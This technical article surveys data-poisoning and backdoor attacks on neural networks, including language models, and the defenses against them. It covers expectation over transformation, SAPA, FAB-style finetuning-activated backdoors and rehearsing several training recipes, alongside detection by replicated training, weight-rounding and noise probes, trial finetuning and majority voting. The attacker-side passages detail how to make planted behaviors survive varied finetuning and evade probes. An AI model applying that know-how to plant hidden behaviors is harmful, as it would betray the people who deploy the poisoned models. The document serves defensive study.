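An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to fool a classifier, such as a photograph of a dog with faint noise that makes the classifier label it a truck. The attacker finds this noise by following the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to the pixels. Some defenses therefore transform each image at random or add noise inside the network. The gradient then differs every time, and an alteration fitted to one transformation may fail under the next.

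A way around this already existed. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced *expectation over transformation* to make altered images that keep fooling a classifier when the angle or viewpoint changes. The attacker looks for the altered image x′ that does best on average:

$$\max_{x'}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(y_t \mid t(x'))\big]$$

Here t is a random transformation, T is the distribution it comes from and y_t is the label the attacker wants. The gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, so the attacker can draw a few transformations at each step and follow their mean gradient. The attacker needs to know the distribution but not which transformation will be drawn. An informed attacker has the same knowledge of the defender's recipes.

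Athalye and colleagues used the method against randomized defenses in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) reports that averaging the gradients defeats many defenses that rely on noise. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reports 0% accuracy for a randomly transforming classifier under this attack. *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022) notes that researchers who propose a randomized defense now have to check that it does more than hide the gradient. Proposals to randomize training should face a similar check.

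Averaging doesn't always work. *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) tested it against five kinds of image processing, and it succeeded against all but one, cropping and rescaling, which changes the layout of the whole image. Averaging also takes more work. In *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023), attackers who could only send queries to a text classifier ran out of queries before averaging worked. With ten times as many queries, it did lower the classifier's accuracy. An attacker who rehearses finetuning before publishing a model has no query limit, but has to pay for the computation.

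### Moving-target classifiers under attack

Other defenses switch between whole models. In *Morphence-2.0*, Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete (2022) describe a pool of classifiers copied from one base model. They randomly change the weights of each copy, then retrain the copies on differently transformed images. Some copies also train on adversarial examples, and a detector sends suspicious inputs to those copies. After a set number of queries, a new pool replaces the old one. They report that this resists four attacks on two datasets of small images better than earlier defenses, without losing accuracy on normal images.

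Rashid and Such tested the original Morphence, which has no such detector, and three other moving-target defenses on malware. Their attacker sends the defense up to about 1,500 programs and uses the answers to train four kinds of substitute model. The attacker then submits a disguised program only if it fools at least three of the four. Against the weakest defenses, this worked 96% of the time on both Android datasets and 42% of the time on a Windows dataset, where the attacker could add features to a program but not remove any. Attackers who used only neural networks as substitutes succeeded about 50% of the time on the Android datasets and 10% on the Windows one.

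Morphence let through only about 1% of these programs on the Windows data, but it did much worse against an attacker who kept altering a program and resubmitting it. That attack's average success rate across all the defenses in the study was between 69% and 90%, depending on the dataset.

Two of the four defenses hardly moved. MTDeep is meant to choose among several models at random, but its optimizer settled on a single model, and DeepMTD creates new models only when the system is idle. This is much like the ignored seeds in the TAR experiments. Morphence and StratDef moved more, used more varied models, and were generally harder to fool. For a defender who randomizes training, this again suggests that a few very different recipes protect better than many similar ones.

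Rashid and Such also sent Morphence the same input thousands of times and estimated from changes in the answer that it replaces its models after about 1,000 queries. They advise defenders to assume that such settings will leak. The publisher of a poisoned model can't run this test before releasing the weights. But if victims put their finetuned models online, the publisher could check which ones show the planted behavior and use the results to prepare the next release.

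### Rehearsing many recipes instead of one

Averaging carries over to training with a small change to FAB's objective. Let ft_c(θ) be the weights after simulated finetuning with recipe c. The attacker replaces the single rehearsal with an average over the defender's recipes:

$$\lambda_{\text{reg}}\,\mathrm{KL}(\theta,\theta_r)\;+\;\lambda_{\text{ml}}\sum_{c\in C} p(c)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\mathrm{ft}_c(\theta))$$

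The attacker can simulate one randomly chosen recipe per update instead of all of them. This gives the correct gradient on average, apart from the error that FAB's shortcut already introduces. A more cautious attacker could minimize the largest loss among the recipes instead of the sum, to try to make the attack work against every recipe, but would then have to simulate all of them to find the largest loss.

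Some attackers already average over several victim models. MetaPoison adjusts its images on many networks at once, and Jin and colleagues optimize their trigger on several finetuned copies of a clean image model. They also penalize triggers that work on the model before finetuning, which helps keep the backdoor dormant until then.

Averaging can find a good compromise only if one exists. Two recipes might move the weights in such different directions that any change that plants the behavior under one prevents it under the other. The attacker would then have to favor one recipe, and choosing the recipe at random would still help the defender. Dormant Backdoor shows that a single attack can work under a dozen recipes, at least for image models. Nobody has looked for such a compromise for FAB.

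### Preparing for the worst nearby model

He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack*, avoid simulating a list of recipes. Ideally, their attacker would consider every model that fits the poisoned data well, whatever training produced it, and choose the poison that does best on the least affected one. Since this is impractical, the attacker looks only at models close to one trained network θ*:

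$$\min_{X_p}\ \max_{\lVert v\rVert\le\rho}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta^*+v)$$

The vector v is a small change to the weights, at most ρ long, that hurts the attack as much as possible. A single gradient step approximates it:

$$v \approx \rho\,\frac{\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta^*)}{\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta^*)\rVert}$$

Suppose one set of poisoned images gives the attacker a loss of 0.1 at θ* but 2.0 a short distance away, while another gives 0.3 and 0.5. An ordinary attacker would choose the first set, but an attacker using SAPA would choose the second, which is more likely to survive a change in the victim's training.

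SAPA is an addition to existing attacks. He et al. combined it with the gradient matching of *Witches' Brew*, which makes a classifier mislabel one chosen photograph, and with Sleeper Agent, a similar method for planting backdoors. They prepared the poisons on one architecture, ResNet18, and poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10. They then trained the victim models from scratch, except for the Vision Transformer, which was pretrained. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

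| Victim's training or architecture | One photograph, without SAPA | One photograph, with SAPA | Backdoor, without SAPA | Backdoor, with SAPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, ResNet18 | 73.1 | 80.1 | 91.8 | 97.1 |
| Adam | 80.2 | 85.4 | 92.3 | 97.7 |
| Cut-Out (hides part of each image) | 82.4 | 90.3 | 97.8 | 100.0 |
| Mix-Up (blends pairs of images) | 58.4 | 65.5 | 69.7 | 76.5 |
| Sharpness-aware training | 74.3 | 80.7 | 79.9 | 85.3 |
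| MobileNetV2 | 68.5 | 75.2 | 30.2 | 37.6 |
| VGG11 | 42.9 | 47.6 | 31.9 | 37.4 |
| Vision Transformer | 36.2 | 41.5 | 24.7 | 26.3 |

SAPA helped the attacker in every case reported. Replacing SGD with Adam gave the victim no protection. Mix-Up was the most effective change to the training procedure, but both attacks still usually succeeded against it.

SAPA seems to have strengthened the attacks by a similar amount against familiar and unfamiliar victims, so the gains don't show that it makes an attack less dependent on the recipe. For the single photograph, switching from SGD to Mix-Up lowered the success rate by 14.7 points without SAPA and by 14.6 with it. The gap between ResNet18 and the Vision Transformer grew slightly with SAPA.

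One reason may be that the search doesn't go far. He and colleagues set ρ to 0.05, and networks that start from different random weights end up much farther apart than that. A network with another architecture has a different weight space. The figures for other architectures are also uncertain. The same paper reports a 37.4% success rate for the VGG11 backdoor in this test, but 94.3% in another test that appears to use the same setup.

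SAPA's clearest advantage is its shorter running time. It was as successful as averaging over many architectures and starting weights, a method whose running time grew steeply as the attacker added networks. In a direct comparison on CIFAR-10, gradient matching with SAPA succeeded 80.1% of the time, compared with 42.5% for MetaPoison.

### Random noise as a substitute for rehearsal

FAB's noise term serves a similar purpose for published weights, but it averages over random changes to the weights, whereas SAPA looks for the worst change. In tests by Gloaguen and colleagues, the noise term raised the attack's success by a factor of about 2.5 on average. With distillation, which FAB's training did not simulate, the noise term raised the advertising rate from 1.3% to 8.9% on PubMedQA and from 1.2% to 6.7% on CodeAlpaca.

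Even with the noise, the rate stayed near zero under several recipes. On PubMedQA, the noise raised it from 0.2% to 0.6% at the doubled learning rate, and from 0.1% to 0.4% with SGD, which probably didn't train the model. On CodeAlpaca, the rate stayed below 0.5% with LoRA, with or without the noise.

The noise also made the attack more sensitive to some changes in the training recipe. On PubMedQA, switching from full finetuning to LoRA cut the success rate by a third without the noise and by four-fifths with it. Lowering the learning rate to 0.00001 also reduced success more with the noise than without it. The noise strengthened the attack most under the default recipe, so a larger average gain doesn't mean that the attacker has prepared for other recipes. An attacker who wants to succeed against LoRA or Adafactor would probably have to rehearse with them.

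### What more rehearsal would cost

The computation required is unlikely to stop this attacker if the model is small. Gloaguen and colleagues saved FAB's advertising model at several points during its preparation. After 500 updates, the model still showed the behavior in 11.2% of answers before finetuning. After 1,000, it did so in 0.9% of answers before finetuning and 54.9% after finetuning on PubMedQA, and further updates added little. If each recipe needs its own 1,000 updates and nothing learned for one helps with another, ten recipes would take 10,000 updates, or about 17 hours at the speed of the original attack. A model with 70 billion parameters would need roughly 60 times as much computation, which is expensive but within reach of a well-funded group.

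A method from June 2026 could make rehearsal much cheaper. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, a safeguard that is meant to keep a model refusing harmful requests after someone finetunes it on harmful examples. PATCHER finetunes a copy for 300 steps on such examples and records how far every weight moved. This list of movements, δ, is the attack vector. PATCHER then trains the original for 1,000 steps to reduce

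$$\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(\theta+\delta)\;+\;(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(\theta),$$

so that the model gives safe answers both as published and after the recorded movement. With 15 rounds, this takes 4,500 simulated steps. Simulating 300 new steps for each of the 15,000 updates would take 4.5 million. The whole procedure took 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety finetuning. Reusing δ has a price, because it becomes outdated as the original changes. In a test on one set of harmful requests, the finetuned model complied with 8.8% when PATCHER renewed δ every 200 steps and with 18.2% when it renewed δ every 1,000.

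PATCHER's developers also studied how long a simulation needs to be. They compare the gradient that the simulation provides with the one that would best prepare the model for the real finetuning run. For T_train simulated steps and T_test real ones, the relative error is at most

$$\eta\,\big(M_-\,T_{\text{test}} + M_+\,G\,(T_{\text{test}}-T_{\text{train}})\big) + O(\eta^2).$$

M₋ and M₊ limit how quickly the gradients on harmful and safe data change as the weights move, and G limits how large the harmful-data gradient can be relative to the safe-data gradient. A longer simulation shrinks the bound's second term. The first term remains even if the simulation is as long as the real run, because PATCHER uses the same shortcut as FAB. The bound assumes that both runs use plain gradient descent with the same data and learning rate, so it doesn't cover a change in the training recipe.

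Simulating 50 training steps gave little protection against 2,000 real ones. Protection improved quickly up to 300 simulated steps and then leveled off. FAB's gains also leveled off long before its simulation was as long as the victim's training. An attacker therefore needs a reasonably long simulation, but not one as long as the real training, and a defender can't rely on longer training alone to defeat the attack.

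Long rehearsals didn't prepare PATCHER equally well for other finetuning recipes. Its developers finetuned protected and ordinary versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mix of harmful examples and arithmetic, changing one setting at a time. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that the models then fulfilled, averaged over three test sets. The top row averages five runs, and the others appear to be single runs.

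| Finetuning recipe | Ordinary safety finetuning | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in the simulation | 51.1 | 20.9 |
| Batch size 8 instead of 4 | 37.4 | 31.3 |
| Cosine schedule | 39.8 | 28.0 |
| Short warm-up, then constant rate | 38.9 | 23.9 |
| Learning rate twice as high | 57.3 | 44.7 |
| Learning rate five times as high | 79.9 | 64.4 |
| RMSProp | 55.7 | 44.9 |
| Muon | 7.1 | 4.0 |

PATCHER lowered the harmful rate by 30 points under the recipe it had simulated, and by at most 16 under any other. Even switching from AdamW to RMSProp, a close relative that also scales its steps by past squared gradients, removed almost two-thirds of the advantage. The low harmful rates under Muon are weak evidence about PATCHER, since the ordinary model hardly became harmful either. The PATCHER paper suggests simulating several optimizers and learning rates. TAR already samples three learning rates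 in its recipe for protecting refusals.

An attacker could copy the method by recording one vector δ_c for each recipe and training the published weights θ so that the model misbehaves at every θ + δ_c. With PATCHER's settings, ten recipes would take 45,000 simulated steps, less than half the number FAB used for one recipe. Whether this would plant a behavior is unknown. PATCHER trains a model to behave the same way before and after finetuning, while this attacker needs the model to behave well at θ and badly a short distance away in ten directions.

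That conflict could make a broader attack easier to notice. Preparing the model with noise helped the attack work after more kinds of finetuning, but it also made the behavior appear more often after changes that a cautious user can try in minutes. When Gloaguen and colleagues rounded FAB's weights to 4 bits without any finetuning, the version prepared with noise advertised in 91.8% of its answers, compared with 55.5% for the version prepared without it. Adding weak random noise to the weights brought out the behavior in 11.6% of answers from the version prepared with noise and 0.3% from the other.

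The effect on the model's abilities is harder to predict. FAB's advertising model lost several points on school science questions, but the drop stayed about the same when preparation was extended from 1,000 to 2,500 updates. After the same later finetuning, PATCHER's model scored 41.9% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 35.7% for the ordinary model. TAR, however, greatly reduced general knowledge. None of these results measures how much ability an attacker would have to give up to hide a behavior that ten different recipes can activate.

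### How good would a general attack have to be?

A general attack can be worth preparing even if its success rate is well below FAB's 43.6%. In the symmetric example based on PubMedQA, drawing from ten recipes limits a specialized attack to 6.61%, so an attack that succeeded on 7% of prompts under all ten would do better. Each similar recipe the defender adds lowers the rate a general attack has to beat, which gives an informed attacker more reason to look for one. A long list therefore protects the defender only if general attacks are also weak.

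No published experiment appears to test a defender who draws training recipes at random against an attacker who has prepared for the same set of recipes. *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2025) probably comes closest. In federated learning, many participants train a shared model on their own data and a server combines their updates. The paper describes an attacker among the participants who knows the honest participants' training settings and chooses its own settings to make a backdoor as successful as possible. But the honest participants' settings are fixed, and the attacker takes part in the training, which the publisher of a poisoned model can't do.

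## Can several different training runs expose a planted behavior?

If changing the training procedure doesn't prevent a planted behavior, a defender may still be able to detect it by training more than once and comparing the results. Programmers faced a similar problem with compilers, which turn source code into a binary, the file of machine instructions that a computer runs.

### A compiler that reinserts its own backdoor

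*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) describes a backdoor that nobody can find by reading source code. Thompson changed the Unix C compiler so that whenever it compiled the login program, it made that program accept an extra password. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this change, so Thompson added a second one. The C compiler is itself written in C, so an old copy has to compile each new one. The second change made the compiler recognize its own source code and insert both changes into the new copy. Thompson could then delete them from the source, and every compiler built with the altered binary would still contain them.

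Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, reports that Thompson used the attack on another group at Bell Labs, which never detected it. The paper develops a way to expose such attacks that Henry Spencer had suggested in 1998. Let A be the suspicious compiler's binary, s its source code and T a compiler from somewhere else. Writing c(s, X) for the binary that compiler X produces from s, the defender compiles the source twice:

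$$B_1 = c(s, T), \qquad B_2 = c(s, B_1)$$

B₁ will usually differ from A because T chooses different machine instructions, but the two should behave the same way, since both are supposed to come from s. They should therefore produce identical files when they compile the same source code. A bit-for-bit match between B₂ and A shows that A does only what its source code describes. Thompson's compiler would fail this test, because its hidden changes came from an earlier binary that played no part in making B₂. T can even contain its own backdoor, as long as it doesn't affect this compilation.

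The method requires that compiling s with A itself reproduce A exactly, a check Wheeler compares to the control in an experiment. An untampered compiler that wrote the current time into its output would fail this check, so the comparison could not show whether it had been tampered with.

Two training runs with different seeds end with different weights, even if nobody has tampered with either. Runs with the same seed may also differ, because processors that share the work can add numbers in varying order, and computers round after each addition. On a typical computer, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. These differences can grow over thousands of training steps. People who download a model also seldom have the pretraining data and program, which are its equivalent of source code, and could rarely afford to repeat the pretraining if they did. The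 defender therefore has to decide how much difference between two models is normal.

### Repeating parts of the training elsewhere

In *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025) measure the normal difference between training runs by having several companies do the same training. Their method, RTTD (Replicate Training To Detect), is for a client who pays a cloud provider to train a model and worries that the provider will plant a backdoor.

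One provider does the whole run in short stretches and returns the weights after each. The client picks some stretches at random and also sends their starting weights, data and recipe to the other providers. The honest providers' models should then differ only by chance. A provider that plants a backdoor has to teach the model a second task, which should make that model's behavior differ more from the others'.

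The client measures the distance between every pair of returned models. With sixteen providers, there are 120 pairs. If eight providers are honest, 28 of those pairs are between honest providers. The client doesn't know which 28, so it sorts all the distances and uses the 28 consecutive values that vary least as the normal range. A provider passes if a statistical test shows that enough of its distances could come from that range.

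RTTD measures the distance between models by their behavior, using a method called Zest. Zest hides random parts of some reference images, records how a model labels the results, and fits a simple formula that describes which parts of each image affect the model's labels. Two models are close if their formulas are similar.

Jia and colleagues ran 15 experiments on image classifiers, with 16 simulated providers in each. In every experiment, eight providers were malicious, and each of those planted a different backdoor. RTTD classified 239 of the 240 providers (99.6%) correctly, and its only error was to flag an honest provider as malicious. In a smaller test with BERT, a language model finetuned to sort news articles by topic, RTTD correctly classified three honest and two malicious providers. Zest works only for classifiers, though, and Jia and colleagues know of no suitable measure for models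 that write text.

Neural Cleanse, a detector tested for comparison, searches a finished model for a small trigger. It missed half of the backdoored models when the malicious provider trained on the backdoor examples at a hundredth of the normal learning rate. Changing the training procedure can therefore help an attacker hide a backdoor.

The same trick defeated RTTD when it compared the models' weights instead of their behavior, because a low learning rate keeps the weights close to where they started, but it didn't defeat Zest. Jia and colleagues then gave the attacker full knowledge of the method, including the reference images in some tests. The attacker also trained a clean model, and trained the backdoored model to label partly hidden images the way the clean one did. This reduced the distance in some cases, but never to the normal range. Knowing the exact reference images made little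 difference. The tests covered only two kinds of backdoor, so a cleverer attacker might still succeed.

The client may also miss an attack by not checking the stretch that the attacker tampered with. If tampering with one stretch is enough, the chance of catching it equals the share of stretches that the client repeats. In a run with 45 stretches, repeating nine gives a 20% chance. If 15 extra providers each repeated those nine stretches, they would use three times as much computation as the original run. Jia and colleagues expect that a backdoor from a single stretch would often fade during later training, which would force the attacker to tamper more often and risk discovery.

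RTTD assumes that malicious providers don't work together, so each deviates in its own way. Their distances are therefore scattered, and only the honest providers form a tight group. About six honest providers were enough for over 95% accuracy, even when they made up 27% of the total. Jia and colleagues also tested a malicious provider that returned five identical backdoored models, alongside ten honest models from two other providers. RTTD still detected the malicious provider, but Jia and colleagues warn that the method could make many mistakes if there were as many colluding models as honest ones.

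RTTD also checks only whether the providers followed instructions. In some experiments, the model already contained a backdoor before the repeated stretch, and RTTD correctly cleared the honest providers. If a client sent a FAB model to 16 honest companies, RTTD would probably flag none of them, because they would all return similar models with the planted behavior.

### Should the recipes match or differ?

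RTTD works best when honest runs produce very similar models. When Jia and colleagues raised the learning rate tenfold, the honest models were so far apart that RTTD could no longer identify the normal range reliably. If a defender deliberately varies the training recipe, a large distance between two models could come from a planted behavior or just from the difference in recipes.

Training with different recipes may make an attack fitted to one of them stand out. Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020), in *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?*, tested poisoned photographs optimized against standard training to ruin a classifier's accuracy on one class. They also trained classifiers on the same photographs with three methods that add random noise to the images. The table shows accuracy on the attacked class of CIFAR-10.

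| Training method | Clean data (%) | Poisoned data (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.7 | 0.4 |
| Random noise | 88.8 | 88.4 |
| SmoothAdv (noise and adversarial examples) | 79.5 | 75.0 |
| MACER (noise and a reward for stable answers) | 87.1 | 88.5 |

A defender who trained one model by the standard method and another with noise would almost certainly notice the difference. An ordinary accuracy test would also reveal an attack this crude, but comparing the two models could help detect subtler ones. The attacker can respond by designing poisons for another kind of training. Mehra and colleagues made new poisons that weaken noise-trained models' resistance to altered images. The effect carried over from one noise-based method to the others, so comparing models from these three methods would probably not have exposed the poisoning.

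A client can combine the two approaches to some extent by drawing one recipe at random and sending it to every provider. The honest runs can still agree, and the publisher of the starting weights couldn't have known the recipe in advance. This works only if every recipe that could be drawn keeps honest runs close together.

### Trial finetuning

A defender who suspects a published model can also finetune a copy as a test. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend testing a model's safety after finetuning instead of relying on tests of the published version. Because FAB's planted advertising behavior appeared within a few hundred steps, a trial can be much shorter than the final run.

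They also suggest two probes that take less compute and involve no training: adding random noise to the weights and rounding the weights to fewer bits. The table shows how often their advertising model mentioned McDonald's under each probe. The last column shows results for a version they prepared without FAB's noise term.

| Probe | FAB (%) | FAB without noise term (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 0.3 |
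| Rounding to 8 bits | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 91.8 | 55.5 |
| Noise, strength 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Noise, strength 1 | 11.6 | 0.3 |
| Noise, strength 2 | 99.1 | 94.5 |
| Noise, strength 3 | 97.7 | 95.6 |

The stronger probes exposed the behavior more clearly than finetuning did, and they take minutes. But a probe that is slightly too weak shows nothing, so a defender should try several strengths. The defender should also run the same probes on a clean model for comparison. Unprompted hamburger advertisements are suspicious in any model, but heavy noise might also weaken a clean model's refusals, which a defender could mistake for a planted jailbreak.

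All these results come from one small model and an attacker who hadn't tried to evade the probes. An attacker could add a term to FAB's objective that rewards good behavior after rounding or noise. This might weaken the attack, since sensitivity to noise seems to help FAB work across different kinds of finetuning, but nobody appears to have tested whether it does.

*All-in-One* gives some idea of how selective a planted behavior can be. Besides the combined attack, Zhan and colleagues prepared versions of Llama-3.1-8B, each for one kind of change. The table shows how often each version mentioned McDonald's after four changes to its weights.

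| Prepared for | Rounding to 4 bits (%) | Deleting 20% of weights (%) | Deleting 10% of layers (%) | Merging with another model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding | 83 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deleting weights | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Deleting layers | 26 | 20 | 74 | 2 |
| Merging | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| All of these | 97 | 47 | 5 | 100 |

A defender who tried only rounding would have missed the planted behavior in two of the five models. The settings used within a method also matter. With the combined attack, deleting 10% of the weights exposed the behavior in 2% of answers, while deleting 30% exposed it in 98%. One rounding method, which uses sample text to choose the rounded values, exposed the behavior in 16% of answers with one text collection and in at least 82% with each of three others.

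Finetuning is slower than these probes but harder to evade, because the attacker needs the behavior to appear after finetuning. Suppose that it appears under a share q of the recipes a defender might use. The chance that at least one of m independent trials brings it out is

$$1-(1-q)^m.$$

If three recipes in ten activate the behavior (q = 0.3), the chance that at least one of five trials activates it is 83%, and nine trials raise the chance to 96%. If only one recipe in ten activates it, the chance with five trials is 41%, and the defender needs 29 trials to reach 95%.

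Five training runs that differ only in their seed reveal little more than one run. The defender should vary the dataset as well as the recipe, and should not rely only on general instruction data like Alpaca, because FAB's advertising behavior stayed hidden when the model was trained on it.

The defender wants the behavior to appear during a trial, so the first trial should use the default recipe, which activated FAB most strongly. For the same reason, that recipe may be a bad choice for the final model. If the trials look clean, the defender can train the final model with another recipe and then test that model as well.

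### Would the tests recognize the behavior?

The formula assumes that the defender notices the behavior whenever it appears. Let s be the chance that the tests recognize it. If this chance is independent for each trial, the probability of catching the behavior is

$$1-(1-qs)^m,$$

which is 56% for q = 0.3, s = 0.5 and m = 5. But the same tests will often miss the same behavior every time. If they either always recognize it or never do, with equal odds, the probability is only half of 83%, or 42%. Repeating the training can't make up for a blind spot in the tests.

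Detecting a rare behavior requires many test prompts. If it appears in 2.5% of answers, as FAB's advertising did with Adafactor, 100 prompts have a 92% chance of showing it at least once. At 0.4%, the chance is 33%, and 1,000 prompts raise it to 98%. The prompts should also cover more than the defender's own task.

Triggered behaviors are the hardest to expose, because a defender who doesn't know the trigger could run dozens of trials and see nothing wrong. After finetuning, FAB's "sudo" model advertised in at most 0.4% of its answers to prompts without the keyword. Zhan and colleagues prepared a Llama model to answer in Chinese when a prompt contained a trigger phrase. After rounding, deletion or merging, the model answered in Chinese on at most 2% of prompts without the phrase, but usually on at least half of those with it.

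### Voting among separately trained models

A defender can also keep several models and take a majority vote, which may block a behavior that the tests missed. In the symmetric example based on FAB, suppose the defender trains three models with three recipes, one of which the attacker prepared for. The model trained with that recipe advertises on 43.6% of prompts, and the other two on 2.5% each. If the three models advertise independently, two or more advertise on about 2.2% of prompts. In the worst case, the two better models advertise on entirely different prompts and the third advertises on all of those prompts too, so a majority advertises on 5%. Both figures are far below the 16.2% average for a single model trained with a randomly drawn recipe.

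Majority voting among three models requires three training runs and three answers to every prompt. It also requires answers that can be put to a vote. A coding agent could upload a file only if at least two of the models' answers call for it, but three differently worded essays have no obvious majority.

Voting can even give a guarantee against poisoned data. The defender splits the training examples into, say, 50 parts, trains a separate model on each part and uses the answer that most of them give. The part an example goes into depends only on that example, so adding a poisoned one changes only one model. This assumes that the other 49 runs would come out the same without it, which requires fixed seeds and exactly repeatable training. Let n₁ be the number of votes for the winning answer and n₂ the number for the runner-up. Adding r poisoned examples can move at most r votes from the winner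 to the runner-up, so it can't have changed the result if

$$2r < n_1 - n_2.$$

With 35 votes against 10, no set of 12 added examples can change the answer. This guarantee, called a *partition-based certificate*, doesn't depend on keeping the training recipe secret or recognizing the trigger.

Even a unanimous vote of 50 models guarantees safety against only 24 poisoned examples, and several attacks on language models have used more. The method may do better in practice, because Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples an attack needs hardly depends on the amount of clean data. If corrupting one model takes 20 poisoned examples, corrupting 26 of the 50 would take about 520. The main drawback is that each model learns from only 2% of the data, which may be too little for a difficult task.

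Jia and colleagues point out that the guarantee fails if the attacker controls the training, because a malicious provider can ignore the prescribed algorithm. It also fails if all 50 models start from the same compromised weights, because the proof relies on each poisoned example reaching only one model. Voting can then make misbehavior more frequent. PersistBD's backdoor worked in 80% of cases after the developer's finetuning. If five agents each misbehaved independently at that rate, a majority would do so in 94% of cases.

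### Independent programs that fail together

Voting and comparison both work best when the models don't fail on the same inputs. Software engineers once hoped that independent development would ensure this. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs for the same task, and the programs vote. Some engineers also proposed testing two versions against each other and treating matching answers as correct.

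Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this hope in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs that decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other, and each program had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million random inputs.

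Six of the programs never failed, and the rest were correct more than 99% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 127 expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Some programmers made the same mistakes. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is false when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as zero. Programs from both universities shared such faults, so a common teacher can't explain them all. Knight and Leveson suspect that some parts of a problem are harder than others and mislead people in similar ways.

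Some supporters of N-version programming criticized the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that some of the critics had misdescribed their work. The original paper says that its result may not extend to other programs, and that voting may still improve reliability, though by less than the assumption of independence predicts.

Models finetuned from the same published weights have much more in common than these programs did, and an attacker may have planted the fault they share. Varying the finetuning recipe exposes the fault only if the attack works under some recipes and fails under others. Dormant Backdoor succeeded at least 94% of the time under all 12 recipes that its developers tried, so a vote among those 12 models would almost certainly have produced the attacker's output. Wheeler's method works because the second compiler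 comes from a different source. For a defender who distrusts a published model, the closest equivalent is to finetune an unrelated base model on the same data and investigate the answers on which the two models disagree. If the defender distrusts the data, a second base model may learn the same backdoor from it, so the comparison should use data from another source.
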